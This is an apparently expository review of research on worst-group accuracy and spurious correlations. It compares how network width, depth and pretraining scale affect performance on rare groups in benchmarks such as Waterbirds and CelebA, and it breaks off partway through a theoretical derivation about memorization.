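# How worst-group accuracy changes with model width, depth and pretraining scale

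## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the ways a model can be made larger

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "landbird" or "waterbird" for a photograph of a bird, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for an online comment. Developers mostly build classifiers by adjusting the parameters of a neural network until its outputs fit a set of labelled examples, and they usually report its average accuracy, the share of new examples it labels correctly. This average can be high even when the network fails on a subgroup. A common cause of such failures is a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in most of the training data but does not determine the label. For example, if most waterbirds in a photo collection have water behind them, a network can label most of the collection correctly from the background but mislabel the few waterbirds that stand on land.

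Larger networks tend to have higher average accuracy, but it is less clear whether size also helps the rare subgroup. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found on two image datasets that larger networks did worse on the rarest group, even though training gave the rare examples extra weight. Later work on pretrained networks, which have already learned from a large general dataset, mostly did not find this harm. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that extra size did no harm and sometimes helped. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that extra size generally helped if training also balanced the labels appropriately. All three studies used the same two image datasets, but they differed in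 the network's starting point, the training objective, and what counted as "larger".

### Groups and the worst of them

The usual example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenery from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have an ocean or a lake behind them, and 95% of the landbirds have a forest.

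The bird is the *core feature*, the property that determines the label. The background is the *spurious attribute*, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A *group* is all the examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land, 1,057 show waterbirds on water, 184 show landbirds on water, and 56 show waterbirds on land. The last two are *minority groups*, meaning groups that are rare in training and whose spurious attribute usually occurs with the other label.

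A classifier that used nothing but the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 images correctly. That is 95%, with every single image in the two minority groups wrong. *Worst-group accuracy* (WGA) exposes this. For a classifier $f$,

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\frac{1}{|D_g|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_g}\mathbf 1[f(x)=y]$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the set of groups, $D_g$ is the set of test examples in group $g$, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when the prediction $f(x)$ matches the label $y$ and 0 otherwise. So one works out the accuracy inside each group and keeps the lowest. *Worst-group error* is one minus this number. Some papers plot the error and others the accuracy, so a rising curve is bad news in the first kind of plot and good news in the second.

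Take an invented test set of 1,000 photographs, in the same proportions as the Waterbirds training set:

| Group | Photographs | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 730 | 726 | 99.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 220 | 209 | 95.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 38 | 30 | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 12 | 6 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 971 | 97.1% |

Average accuracy is 97.1% and WGA is 50%. If the classifier got all twelve waterbirds on land right, the average would rise to only 97.7%, but WGA would rise to 78.9%, because landbirds on water would now be the worst group. *Worst group* and *minority group* therefore mean different things, though the two usually coincide. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) defines the worst group by the results of a particular method and the minority group by the data alone. The invented figures are close to real ones. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues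 fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network with 50 layers, on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% WGA.

### The other benchmarks

Three more datasets appear often in work on model size. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities' faces, labeled by whether the person has blond hair. The spurious attribute is gender, and in the training set 24% of the women are blond, compared with 2% of the men. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing") in the second sentence, and 76% of the training pairs with such a word are contradictions. CivilComments consists of online comments labeled toxic or not toxic. The spurious attribute is whether the comment mentions an identity group such as women,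 Muslims or Black people. Of the comments that mention one, 16% are toxic, compared with 8% of the rest.

The table gives the counts from LaBonte and colleagues. Class imbalance is the ratio of the most common label to the least common one.

| Dataset | Class imbalance | Rarest group in training | Training examples in that group | Test examples in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3.31:1 | waterbirds on land | 56 of 4,795 | 642 |
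| CelebA | 5.71:1 | blond men | 1,387 of 162,770 | 180 |
| CivilComments | 7.85:1 | toxic, no identity mentioned | 12,731 of 269,038 | 6,455 |
| MultiNLI | none | second sentence follows, with a negation word | 1,521 of 206,175 | 886 |

(For CivilComments the group counts in the same paper work out at 7.82:1, a difference too small to matter.)

CivilComments has two versions. The one in the table merges all identities into a single yes-or-no attribute, which gives four groups. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, pairs each of eight identities with each of the two labels and takes the lowest accuracy over the 16 groups. WGAs from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable.

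CelebA results need even more care, because the name can refer to different tasks. Annotators marked many traits on each face, and researchers can make a task from almost any pair of them. Pham and colleagues used one task that pairs blond hair with gender and another that pairs lipstick with earrings. In one series of experiments, the worst-group error of their larger models was near 50% on the first task and near 30% on the second.

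WGA results from different papers are not necessarily comparable, even when the label and attribute are the same. For ordinary training of a ResNet-50 on blond hair and gender, the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues reports a WGA of 41.1%, while *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reports 79.7%. Sagawa's team used default settings and trained until the network had fitted the data. Idrissi's team tried 50 combinations of settings and kept the model with the best WGA on a validation set, a separate set of examples for choosing between models. The training recipe alone can therefore change WGA by nearly 39 points, so the relevant comparisons of model size are those within a single paper, where the recipe stays the same while the network grows.

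The datasets also differ in how much the spurious attribute contributes to errors on the worst group. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared two models on each dataset, one from ordinary training and one whose training penalized use of the spurious attribute. Their statistic $K$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the second model assigns to the correct labels in the worst test group to the probability that the first assigns to them. A large $K$ means that the spurious correlation causes much of the failure on that group. They got 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, 1.00 for CivilComments and −0.15 for MultiNLI. So if WGA on MultiNLI rises with model size, the larger model may simply be better at comparing sentences, and the negation words may contribute little to the gain. Bell and colleagues also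 found that WGA scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across 22 training methods, so a result on one dataset is weak evidence about the other. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026), a paper on reducing reliance on spurious attributes, still tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI.

### What the training minimizes

Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), looks for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all training examples. The loss is a number that is large when the network's output is far from the correct label. In Waterbirds, the 56 waterbirds on land account for about 1% of the terms in that average.

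*Reweighting* multiplies each example's loss by $1/\hat p_g$, where $\hat p_g$ is the share of the training set that belongs to the example's group, so every group counts equally. On Waterbirds, one waterbird on land gets the weight of about 62 landbirds on land. *Subsampling* balances the groups by discarding examples from the larger ones until all are the same size. This leaves 224 images there, 56 in each of the four groups, and discards more than 95% of the data.

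Both methods need a group annotation for every training example, and these annotations cost money. *Class balancing* needs only the labels. It makes each label count equally by discarding examples of the common labels, sampling the rare ones more often, or giving the rare ones more weight in the loss. It does not directly address the spurious attribute. Discarding landbirds until they match the waterbirds in number leaves 1,113 of each, but about 95% of the landbirds are still on land, and the number on water falls from 184 to roughly 56. On CelebA, balancing this way removes only faces without blond hair, so all 1,387 blond men stay and their share of the training set rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

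Terms vary between papers. Idrissi and colleagues call drawing rare examples more often "reweighting", while LaBonte and colleagues call it "upsampling" and use "subsetting" for discarding examples. Idrissi and colleagues' table of group sizes also swaps the two Waterbirds labels.

A network *interpolates* its training set when it labels every training example correctly. As a network grows, its training error falls, and the size at which the error first reaches zero is the *interpolation threshold*. Networks beyond that size are *overparameterized*. The threshold depends on the data and on how long and how hard the network is trained, so parameter count alone does not determine it. The largest language network that LaBonte and colleagues tried has 109 million parameters, several hundred for each training pair in MultiNLI, but it did not interpolate that dataset.

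Interpolation matters because a network can fit the rare group perfectly in training and still fail on it at test time. In the 2019 paper, the ERM networks of Sagawa and colleagues correctly labelled at least 99.9% of the worst group's training examples on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, but their test WGA was 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7%, respectively. Giving the rare group extra weight has little effect on such a network, since a loss near zero stays near zero when multiplied by 62.

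### Four things called size

*Width* is the number of units or channels in each layer, and *depth* is the number of layers. Either can increase while the other stays fixed. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, comes in several sizes. At four layers, increasing the width from 256 to 512 units raises the parameter count from 11.2 to 28.8 million. Increasing the depth from four layers to eight at 512 units raises it further, to 41.4 million.

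The *total number of parameters* combines width and depth, and it can mislead. ResNet-50 has up to 2,048 channels in a layer and ResNet-34 has up to 512, yet they have 23.5 and 21.3 million parameters, because they use different building blocks. In ConvNeXt-V2, the family of image networks that LaBonte and colleagues scaled, the three smallest models differ only in width, while the step to the largest model adds both width and much more depth. A curve of WGA against parameters for that family therefore cannot separate the effects of width and depth.

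The fourth quantity is the *amount of pretraining data*. *Pretraining scale* covers both this amount and the size of the pretrained network. The two need to be separated because developers often give their bigger networks more data, so in a simple comparison of released models, an effect of the data can look like an effect of size. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) treats them as separate factors across 194 released models that link images to text, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and 13 million to 12.8 billion training samples. LaBonte and colleagues avoided the problem with their image networks by pretraining every size on the same dataset, ImageNet-1K.

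Anyone using a pretrained network must also choose how much of it to change for the new task. *Full fine-tuning* updates all its weights. A *linear probe* trains only a new output layer on top of frozen features, so a larger pretrained network provides different features but adds few trainable weights. *Last-layer retraining* takes a fine-tuned network and refits its output layer on balanced examples held back from training. *In-context learning* changes no weights, and a language model instead picks up the task from examples in its prompt.

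### Why worst-group accuracy is noisy

CelebA's test set contains 180 images of blond men, so each one accounts for 0.56 points of WGA. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the test set has $n$ examples of it, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a WGA of 47.8% on 180 images, this is 3.7 points, which matches the error that the 2019 paper reports. If two models had independent errors, the difference between their measured WGAs would have a standard deviation of about five points from chance alone. Testing both on the same 180 images reduces this somewhat.

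If the Waterbirds test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 64 of its waterbirds would be on land, and the measured accuracy for that group would have a standard deviation of about 6 points. Sagawa and colleagues instead put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set, which gives 642 waterbirds on land and lowers the standard deviation to about 2 points. They could do this only because they composed the images themselves. They compute average accuracy by weighting the four group accuracies by the training proportions.

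Measured worst-group accuracy is biased downward because the lowest of several noisy accuracies is, on average, lower than the true lowest accuracy. This bias tends to grow with more groups and with smaller test sets per group.

A larger test set does not reduce noise from training. Whatever a network learns specifically about waterbirds on land comes from 56 images, and LaBonte and colleagues note that the dataset contains some wrong labels. Idrissi and colleagues ran each setting five times, and the standard deviation of ERM's WGA across runs was 1.0 point on Waterbirds and 3.7 on CelebA. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, studied this kind of variation by training a small network 50 times on census data and measuring the gap in error rates between men and women. The gap varied little when only the random initial weights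 changed, but a lot when only the order of the training examples changed. It also varied widely from one pass through the data to the next, while overall performance held steady. Their measure is a gap between two groups rather than WGA, but the cause they identify, unstable predictions on under-represented groups, should affect both.

To account for noise in training, Pham and colleagues average each group's error over the last ten passes through the data, and LaBonte and colleagues train every model three times and plot the spread. When each model size is trained only once, the order of the training data could easily produce a difference of two or three points between neighbouring sizes.

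## Networks trained from scratch as width and depth grow

The belief that larger networks do worse on rare groups comes largely from two experiments that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2020, one on CelebA and one on Waterbirds. In each, they trained models of increasing size with a loss reweighted by group and measured the worst-group error. As the models grew past the point of fitting the training data, average error fell and worst-group error rose. Only the CelebA experiment trained a whole network from scratch, starting with random weights.

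### Widening a ResNet-10 on CelebA

The CelebA experiments used a ResNet-10, a ten-layer relative of the ResNet-50, with widths from 1 to 96. Width here is the number of channels in the first layers, and later layers have fixed multiples of it. A standard ResNet has a width of 64. The number of weights in a convolutional layer grows with the product of input and output channels, so the widest network has several thousand times as many parameters as the narrowest. Every network trained for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) at the same learning rate (the size of each update), with a weak penalty on large weights and no random crops or flips of the images.

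At width 1, the worst-group error was 12.4% on the training images and 25.6% on the test images. As the width grew, the training error fell to zero and the worst-group test error rose above 60%. The worst group for these large networks was blond men. The networks labelled all 1,387 in the training set correctly but mislabelled more than 108 of the 180 in the test set. The worst-group test error rose by more than 34 points, while sampling error on a group of 180 is three or four points.

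### A frozen network underneath on Waterbirds

The Waterbirds experiment was of a different kind, which is easy to miss because the two sets of curves look so alike. Sagawa and colleagues did not train an image network on Waterbirds at all. They passed each photograph through a ResNet-18 that had already learned from ImageNet, left its weights unchanged, and kept the list of numbers $x$ that its last layer produced. They then multiplied $x$ by a random matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, replaced negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU), and fitted a linear classifier to the $m$ numbers that came out:

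$$\text{score}(x)=w\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx),\qquad W\in\mathbb R^{m\times d},\quad w\in\mathbb R^{m}$$

The matrix $W$ also stayed fixed, so training adjusted only the $m$ weights in $w$. Model size in this experiment means $m$, the number of random features, which ranged from 1 to 10,000. The lowest worst-group test error was 26.6%, from a model with 90 random features and a worst-group training error of 17.7%. Among models with no training errors, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

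This experiment is closer to a linear probe than to training from scratch. One advantage is that the numbers $x$ are the same for every $m$, so the larger models cannot have done worse on the rare group because they learned worse features of birds. Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that a large model can memorize the rare examples instead of learning what identifies them. For networks trained from scratch, however, the 2020 evidence covers only one architecture on one dataset, with only the width changing.

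### The same models without reweighting

Sagawa and colleagues also repeated both experiments with ERM. The worst-group test errors were:

| Experiment | Objective | Best small model | Models with no training errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-10 | reweighted | 25.6% (width 1) | above 60% |
| CelebA, ResNet-10 | ERM | above 50% | above 50% |
| Waterbirds, random features | reweighted | 26.6% (90 features) | 42.4% or more |
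| Waterbirds, random features | ERM | about 44% | about 44% |

With ERM, average error still fell as models grew, reaching 4.6% on CelebA at width 96 and 4.2% on Waterbirds with 6,000 random features. Worst-group error was high throughout.

Reweighting helped the small models a great deal but did almost nothing for models that had fitted the training set. On Waterbirds, the best interpolating model with reweighting came within two points of ERM, which is about the sampling error for the worst group. Size hurt in these experiments because larger models lost the gain from reweighting, which networks trained with ERM never had.

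Short versions of the 2020 result often omit the condition that the groups were labelled. *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, a workshop poster by Pham, Chan and colleagues, describes in its summary a "popular belief" that overparameterization increases worst-group error on datasets with spurious correlations, but adds that the earlier work had labelled groups. The 2020 experiments don't support this belief for ordinary training, since they found ERM models poor at every size. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (Maity, Roy and colleagues, 2022) also separates the two cases. It summarizes the empirical work as showing that overparameterized ERM models perform better on minority groups when the groups are unknown, and that ERM on subsampled data gives state-of-the-art results when the groups are known. The first claim overstates the benefit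 for networks trained from scratch, where extra size has mostly made no difference.

### Making a large network behave like a small one

Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty on large weights from 0.0001, the default for their ResNets, to 0.1, which caused even their largest models to make training errors. With reweighting, these models had much lower worst-group error than equally large models with a weak penalty. With ERM, the strong penalty did not help.

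They also fixed the Waterbirds model at 10,000 random features and varied the penalty from $10^{-9}$ to 100. Worst-group error was lowest with a strong penalty that left some training errors, while average error was lowest with almost no penalty. Interpolating the training data thus seems to matter more than the parameter count.

With the strong penalty, larger reweighted models now did better on Waterbirds over the range of sizes tried, but on CelebA the best worst-group error still came from a network too small to interpolate. The CelebA comparison also changes the learning rate as well as the penalty. Sagawa and colleagues chose the largest rate at which training was stable, which was 0.0001 under the strong penalty instead of 0.01.

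Balancing the groups by subsampling instead of reweighting reversed the effect of width on worst-group error. With subsampling, larger networks had lower average and worst-group error on both datasets. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 1,387 images from each group, or 5,548 in total (3.4% of the training set). A large ResNet-10 trained on these images had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small network, trained with reweighting on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%.

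The subsampled networks trained for 500 epochs instead of 50, but their epochs were so short that they processed only about a third as many images. Subsampling reduced average accuracy. The widest ERM network had an average error of 4.6%, less than half that of its subsampled counterpart.

### Ordinary training across several architectures

Pham and colleagues studied the case without group labels, so they used ERM. For images they trained ResNets, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) and MobileNets (small networks for phones and similar devices), and for sentence pairs they used BERT. The tasks were Waterbirds, MultiNLI, and the blond-hair and lipstick tasks from CelebA. They trained until accuracy on the training set was at or close to 100%, and averaged each group's error over the last ten epochs. To get confidence intervals, they reshuffled the training, validation and test sets,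 keeping the group proportions the same, and trained again.

They ran the VGG and MobileNet series only from pretrained weights. The from-scratch results come from ResNets and BERT, with width and depth in separate series:

| Varied | Networks | Tasks | Effect on worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | ResNet-18 at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of its normal width | Waterbirds, both CelebA tasks | negligible |
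| Depth | ResNets from 18 to 152 layers | Waterbirds, both CelebA tasks | negligible |
| Width and depth | BERT in several sizes | MultiNLI | negligible |

Pretrained networks of the same architectures had lower worst-group error, and on Waterbirds and MultiNLI it fell further as they grew.

The flat curves for networks trained from scratch agree with the ERM results of Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy could have fallen further as the networks grew, so the curves are not flat just because it had reached its minimum. Pham and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 39.5% for ERM on Waterbirds, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but a classifier that used only the background would score 0%.

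The narrow range of sizes limits what the curves can show, however. A full-width ResNet-18 has about 16 times as many parameters as a quarter-width one, whereas the 2020 CelebA experiment covered a range of several thousand times. The networks in the series also all trained to nearly perfect accuracy, so almost all of them lie beyond the interpolation threshold, and the 2020 experiments found that worst-group error changed as models crossed it. Pham and colleagues partly filled this gap by rerunning the two 2020 set-ups with ERM, widening a ResNet-10 on CelebA and adding random features on Waterbirds. Worst-group error did not rise with size on any of the three tasks. On blond hair and gender it fell slightly and then levelled off, and on Waterbirds it fell and then stayed around 50% beyond 1,000 features. For the lipstick task they report a slight fall in one place and no change in another.

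The other limit is that every network in a series was trained with the same settings. The ResNets trained from scratch, from 18 layers to 152, all used 100 epochs, a starting learning rate of 0.01 and a weight penalty of 0.0001. The best settings probably differ with size, so a flat curve might hide an improvement that better settings would have shown. *The effects of scale on worst-group performance* (2022), a student project, trained ResNets and vision transformers of several sizes on CelebA and Waterbirds, some from scratch and some pretrained, and found no consistent trends. It attributes this to running nearly every combination of options only once and not tuning each size separately. The project is thin evidence, but it shows how easily noise in worst-group error can hide a trend with size.

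### Why width and depth are hard to compare

The reweighted CelebA experiment varied only width, and the study by Pham and colleagues used only ERM, so neither tested whether deeper networks lose the benefit of reweighting as wider ones do. That comparison would also be difficult to make on standard image networks.

The common ResNets differ in more than depth. From the 34-layer to the 50-layer network, the building block also changes and the final features become four times as wide. If worst-group error changed between those two networks in a series from 18 to 152 layers, the cause could be the additional layers, the different block, or the wider input to the classifier.

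Second, doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the parameter count, while doubling the number of layers at the same width roughly doubles it. Whether width or depth appears to affect worst-group accuracy more can therefore depend on whether a comparison increases both by the same factor or by the same number of parameters.

Third, deeper networks are often harder to train, so their results may reflect poor optimization as well as depth. Tuning each size separately reduces this problem but requires many more training runs.

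Fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, avoid the first problem because they have only one kind of layer. Two studies used such networks on synthetic data and varied both width and depth.

### When networks use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets in which several features predict the label and one is simpler than the rest. They measured a feature's simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, because positive examples lie on one side of zero and negative examples on the other. A "7-slab" feature needs six, because the two labels alternate in seven bands along a line.

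To test whether a network relied on a feature, they shuffled the feature's values among the examples so that it no longer carried any information about the label. If performance falls to chance, the network depends on that feature, and if performance doesn't change, the network ignores it.

The experiment that bears most directly on rare groups used 50 features. The first was a linear feature with noise, and no linear boundary on it could exceed 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 was a 7-slab feature that determined the label exactly. In the terms used so far, the noisy feature resembles a spurious attribute, the 49 others resemble core features, and the roughly 5% of examples that the noisy feature mislabels resemble minority groups. Shah and colleagues trained networks with one or two hidden layers and 100, 200 or 300 units per layer on 40,000 examples. For each of the six networks, they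 tried 180 combinations of training settings and kept the best. Test accuracy was:

| Hidden layers | Width 100 | Width 200 | Width 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| 2 | 94.5% | 94.6% | 94.7% |

When Shah and colleagues shuffled the noisy feature, the accuracy of all six networks fell to between 49.7% and 49.8%, which is chance level. Networks of the same sizes reached 100% test accuracy when the noisy feature was absent, so they had the capacity to do better, but with it present they used it alone. Most of the six also reached training accuracy between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had memorized most of the training examples for which the noisy feature gives the wrong label. On new examples, their error rate was about the same as that of the noisy feature alone. Neither tripling the width nor adding a second layer changed this.

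The result also held at more extreme widths on related data without the noise. Networks with one hidden layer of 2,000 units still used only the single simple feature when the data also had 249 complex ones. Shah and colleagues found the same with small convolutional and recurrent networks of one and two layers. They also tested four standard image networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or a truck. GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. With both halves present, shuffling the digits lowered all four networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

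These networks relied completely on the simple feature, so the experiments cannot show whether greater size increases that reliance. They show only that size did not reduce it within the ranges tried. Except in the noisy version, the datasets also differ from Waterbirds in that the simple feature was right for every training example, so a network could use it alone and make no training errors.

Later work has found that this extreme reliance depends on how the networks are trained. Shah and colleagues had seen no difference between SGD, the basic training algorithm, and Adam, a common alternative that adapts the step size for each weight. But *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a difference on another task, in which a small coloured patch in the corner of each digit image predicts the label. Two-layer networks trained with Adam relied more on the digit and less on the patch than those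 trained with SGD.

*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) again pairs digits with photographs and changes only the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. Networks with the standard ReLU relied mostly on the digits. Two learned activation functions shifted the preference towards one half of the picture or the other, but with enough training steps the networks still came to rely mainly on the simple half. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same kind of task. Treating only the top-ranked components of a trained network as important, it finds that networks generally respond to the photographs. A network may thus contain information about the core feature that its predictions barely use, which is one reason that refitting only the output layer can help.

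### Depth at a fixed width

The other study of fully connected networks, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), did find an effect of depth. It distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often the feature points to the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Its generated examples had two hidden features, a core feature that pointed to the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut that did so 85% of the time. In the 100-dimensional input to the network, the shortcut was 64 times larger than the core feature. The best classifier would use both features but rely more on the core one, while a network biased toward large inputs would rely more on the shortcut.

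After training on 3,200 examples, each network labelled 900 probe points spread evenly over all combinations of the two features. From these labels, Hermann and colleagues computed

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(s_i)\right|-\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(c_i)\right|\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of probe points, $\hat y_i$ is the label for point $i$ (0 or 1), $s_i$ is the shortcut value and $c_i$ is the core value. A network that follows only the shortcut scores 1, and one that follows only the core feature scores −1. The shortcut was informative in its own right, and so Hermann and colleagues subtracted the reliance of the best possible classifier. What remains is the *shortcut bias*, the part of the reliance that the statistics of the data do not justify.

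Shortcut bias increased with depth across a grid of network widths and depths, with results averaged over ten runs for each network. This result is easier to interpret than a comparison of ResNets because the layers are all of one kind and the data stay fixed. But it does not give a worst-group accuracy and supports only a qualitative prediction of one. A network with more shortcut bias should make more errors on examples where the shortcut is wrong, but how many more depends on how often the shortcut and the intended feature disagree and by how much.

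The data may explain the difference from the flat depth curves of Pham and colleagues. In the synthetic task, the shortcut's advantage was known and very large, and the networks could still vary in how much they used the core feature. A ResNet trained from scratch on Waterbirds has to learn what a bird looks like from only 4,795 photographs, and its worst-group error is already high at 18 layers. Depth might have a real effect on reliance on the shortcut that is too small to show when the error is already so high.

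Hermann and colleagues looked for availability in real images by training a ResNet-18 from scratch on small samples of Waterbirds, varying how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds with a conflicting background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour raised that accuracy. The background in Waterbirds thus seems to be more available than the bird, as well as predictive of the label. Greater depth could in principle increase this advantage, but the experiment used only one depth, so it doesn't test this.

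Experiments on this subject from 2025 and 2026 have mostly varied something other than depth, so the 2023 grid remains the clearest evidence of the effect of adding layers at a fixed width. The nearest recent work, Tsoy's *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025), examines layers one at a time within a trained network. Tsoy trained VGG, ResNet, ConvNeXt and DeiT (an image transformer) on clean and skewed versions of CIFAR-10, Waterbirds and CelebA, and measured how much each layer contributed to the loss of accuracy. The shortcut was spread across layers. Shallow layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while deeper layers mostly forgot core features that were useful on the clean data. The pattern varied with the dataset and the architecture. Because Tsoy compared layers within a network and not deep networks with shallow ones, the results don't show whether a network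 with more deep layers forgets more.

Training set size may matter more than network width or depth. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which the learner must describe both its rule and the examples that the rule does not explain. A simple shortcut has a short description, but its exceptions add up as the data grow, and past some point a more complex rule gives a shorter total description. As training data increased, networks on the paper's partly synthetic benchmark moved from shortcuts to complex features in the order this predicts. By that account, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set are too few exceptions to make a background-based rule's total description longer than a more complex rule's. Training a larger network from scratch on the same 4,795 photographs does not add to those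 exceptions.

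## Why a larger model can do worse on the rare group: simulation and theory

In the 2020 experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds, larger reweighted models did worse on the rarest group. The cause is hard to identify from photographs, because waterbirds on land might also be harder to recognise than other birds, or have more wrong labels. Sagawa and colleagues therefore generated data in which the groups differ only in the label and the spurious attribute, then proved a theorem about a simplified version of that data.

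### The synthetic data

Each example has a label $y$ and a spurious attribute $a$, both either 1 or −1, and a list of 200 numbers for the model to use. The first 100 numbers depend on the label and the other 100 on the attribute:

$$x_{\text{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\;100\,I_{100}),\qquad x_{\text{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\;I_{100})$$

So each core number is 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 10, and each spurious number is 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of the two variances, 100, measures how much more clearly the spurious numbers indicate the attribute than the core numbers indicate the label. Of the 3,000 training examples, 2,700 are in the majority, where $a$ equals $y$, and the other 300 have $a$ and $y$ of opposite sign. The model is the reweighted random-features classifier from the Waterbirds experiment, with no penalty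 on large weights.

A model too small to fit the training set had the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%. Past the interpolation threshold, worst-group error rose and levelled off at about 55%, even though the larger models had lower average error.

The average of the 100 core numbers has a standard deviation of 1 around $y$, so a classifier that used only the sign of that average would be wrong 15.9% of the time in every group. Even the best small model did much worse. The average of the spurious numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.1 around $a$, so a classifier that used only that average would mislabel practically every minority example. An error of 55% therefore means that the large models relied on the spurious numbers but did not follow them completely.

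Sagawa and colleagues then changed the data to see what the harm depended on. When they centred the spurious numbers on zero, so that these carried no information about $a$, or made the groups equal in size, the lowest worst-group error came from a model beyond the threshold. When they kept the core variance at 100 and made the spurious numbers noisier, the harm shrank, and small models beat large ones only when the spurious variance was no higher than the core variance. Average error fell with model size in every setting. The harm to the rare group thus needed both a large majority and a spurious feature at least as clear as the core one.

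### Memorizing as little as possible

A model that labels every training example correctly can fit the examples that its chosen feature gets wrong by memorizing them, which means using quirks of an individual example that don't help classify any other. If the model relies on the spurious feature, it must memorize the minority examples, whereas if it relies on the core feature, it must memorize every example, in any group, whose core feature values point to the wrong label. If training favours solutions that memorize less, it will favour the spurious feature whenever the minority is small and the core feature is noisy.

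To make "memorize" precise, Sagawa and colleagues simplified the data to one core number, one spurious number and $N$ noise numbers with

$$x_{\text{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\;\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{N}I_N\right)$$

Model size is now $N$, since a linear classifier has one weight per input. The squared length of an example's noise vector is about $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ whatever $N$ is, and when $N$ is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are nearly perpendicular. Adding $\alpha$ times one example's noise vector to the classifier's weights therefore raises that example's score by about $\alpha\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ and barely changes other examples' scores. It also adds about $\alpha^2\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ to the squared length of the weights, so raising one example's score by $\Delta$ increases that squared length by about $\Delta^2/\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$.

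The cost matters because of which solution training reaches. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, logistic regression without a penalty converges in direction to the classifier that solves

$$\min_w\|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every training example } i$$

This is the minimum-norm separator, also known as the max-margin classifier. It fits everything with the smallest possible weights, and memorization uses up weight.

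Now compare two ways of meeting the constraints. A classifier that ignores the core number needs one moderate weight on the spurious number, which satisfies the constraint for the majority, plus a memorization cost for each minority example. A classifier that ignores the spurious number has to memorize a constant fraction of all the examples. With $n_{\min}$ minority examples out of $n$, and constants $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\gamma_3$, the two propositions behind the theorem are

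$$\|w_{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\le\gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}},\qquad \|w_{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ge\frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

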